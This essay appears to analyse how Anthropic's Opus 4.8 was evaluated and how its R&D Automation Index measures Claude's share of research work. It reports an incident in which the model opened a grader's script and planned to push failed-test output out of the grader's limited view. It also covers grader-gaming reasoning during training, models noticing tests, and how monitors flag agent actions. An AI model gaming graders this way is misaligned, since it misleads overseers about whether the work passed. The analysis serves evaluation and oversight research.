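Opus 4.8 never started sabotage on its own in UK AISI's tests, and UK AISI concluded that it behaved much like Opus 4.7. Anthropic's audit found a broad improvement over Opus 4.7. Both results can be true because Opus 4.7 had almost no failures on UK AISI's sabotage tests, which left little room to improve, and because those tests don't cover flattery, omissions in reports or most of the other qualities that Anthropic's judges scored.

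Andon Labs reviewed how Opus 4.8 behaved while running a simulated retail business and found no clear cases of the worrying conduct that earlier models had shown in that test. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's training in business skills also made it less honest, and that it left this training out for Opus 4.8. The new model behaved better but earned less, partly because it fell for more scams. This is evidence that the behaviour really changed, since the missing training is a plausible cause and a judge's leniency would not explain the lower earnings. But the test covered only one simulated business and did not check most of the 15 dimensions.

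Even a perfectly accurate outside judge scores only how a model acts during a test, so it can't correct for a model that behaves differently when it notices the test. Opus 4.8 could easily distinguish Anthropic's fully simulated sessions from real ones, but had more trouble with sessions that continued real coding work. Anthropic also weakened the model's internal signs that it was in a test and saw only modest changes in behaviour, which is somewhat reassuring.

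### When the agent thinks about its grader

During training, Opus 4.8 increasingly speculated about how a grader would assess its work, which was the trend that most concerned Anthropic. In about 0.1% of training episodes, it considered how to satisfy the grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. This figure comes from summaries that Opus 4.7 wrote of several hundred thousand records, and it includes only reasoning that Opus 4.8 put into words. Anthropic also analyzed the model's internal activity and found similar unspoken reasoning in a small but not negligible share of episodes.

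In one case during internal use, an AI grader was supposed to stop Opus 4.8 from finishing too early. The grader saw only the last 400 kilobytes of the record and kept rejecting the work because of failed tests. Opus 4.8 opened the grader's script, decided that the rejection was wrong, and planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to produce enough output from passing tests to push every earlier failure out of the grader's view. A similar trick could also work on a judge that drops the middle of a long record.

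Anthropic found that such attempts were very rare and reports that the speculation didn't increase misbehaviour overall. That conclusion rests partly on scores from the same kind of judge, and those scores would also improve if the model had only got better at satisfying graders. The tests with known faults are less exposed to this problem and also show a large improvement, so at least part of the gain is probably real.

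### How much of its research Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduces the R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of Anthropic's AI research and development Claude performs. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The ratings draw on internal work records such as Slack messages. The share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work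 had reached at least AL3, and none had reached AL5.

These figures put more than 64% of the work at AL3, one level below the threshold. The boundary is vague because "close direction" is hard to distinguish from "supervision". If a judge moved one in ten of the AL3 tasks up a level, the index would rise by more than 6 points with no change in the work. Leniency could explain several points of the rise but is unlikely to explain all of it, since the judge would have had to raise the level of more than a quarter of all the work at AL3 or above.

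If one model rated the February and August records together, the rise can't be due to a change in how strictly the judge scored, but it could be due to a change in the records. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. Where agents write more of the records, they write more of the evidence about their own role. A message such as "I designed and ran the experiment" might persuade a judge that Claude led the task, even if a researcher had specified every step in a meeting.

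The work itself may also have changed. In a comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, a reader objected to measuring the share of work that AI does, because having AI changes which work a company takes on. For example, people might lead 100 tasks in February. In August they might still lead those 100, while Claude leads 35 small experiments that nobody would previously have had time for. Claude's share would rise from zero to 26% (35/135) without it taking over any of the researchers' existing work, though the new experiments may be valuable.

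Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic recognises some of these problems, including the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Raj's *AI is now building AI* adds that the company plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor key metrics. The evaluators could start by having people rate a random sample of each month's tasks without seeing the model's ratings. With 200 tasks, a figure of 26% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. That is precise enough to confirm a rise from 1% to 26%, but not the average monthly increase of about 4 points.

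The same post also reports figures on monitoring agents, which need a similar check. An automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000 agent decisions in August. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of the most urgent. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely did anything wrong or that the monitor missed much of what they did wrong. People would have to read some unflagged records to find out which.

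### Outside evidence on the pace of research

Forecasters have already begun to extrapolate the index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Mowshowitz, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) Todd notes that other methods give similar dates. But extrapolating the index also extrapolates any drift in the judge's ratings and any change in the mix of tasks.

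METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff for the assessment. The estimate depends on which models it includes. Mowshowitz points out that an earlier Anthropic system card gave a figure of about 1.7, before recent internal models were added to the data.

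METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, mainly because AI helps researchers rather than because it works autonomously. This is consistent with an index in which most tasks are at AL3 and none are at AL5. But METR measured how fast models improve, not who leads each task, so its result doesn't validate the 26%.

Its evidence also shows how far impressions of AI's contribution can differ from measured progress. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The self-ratings don't contradict the measured progress, because a person can write code 12 times as fast and still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. But the index also draws on Slack, and a judge that reads enthusiastic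 messages may overrate what Claude did.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's work either. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make checking harder, but argued that the details could help other companies go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

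A company's figures about itself can be too low as well as too high. METR concluded that Anthropic's August public risk report understated how much the company's AI development had accelerated, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A developer may want to look advanced to investors and cautious to regulators, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess.

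Anthropic suggests that other companies could publish similar measurements. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI had given an update earlier in September on its own attempts to automate research. If each company had its own model rate its own staff's work, readers couldn't compare the results, because a difference between 35% at one company and 26% at another might come from a more lenient judge or from agents that write more. Outside evaluators with access to both companies could use the same judge to rate samples from each and compare its ratings with human ratings.

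Models are easier to compare on tasks from outside the companies that make them. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced a test of six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's work. None of the models met Epoch's standard for its employees. An agent that falls short of that standard can still "lead" a task at AL4, where a person supervises and can correct the result.
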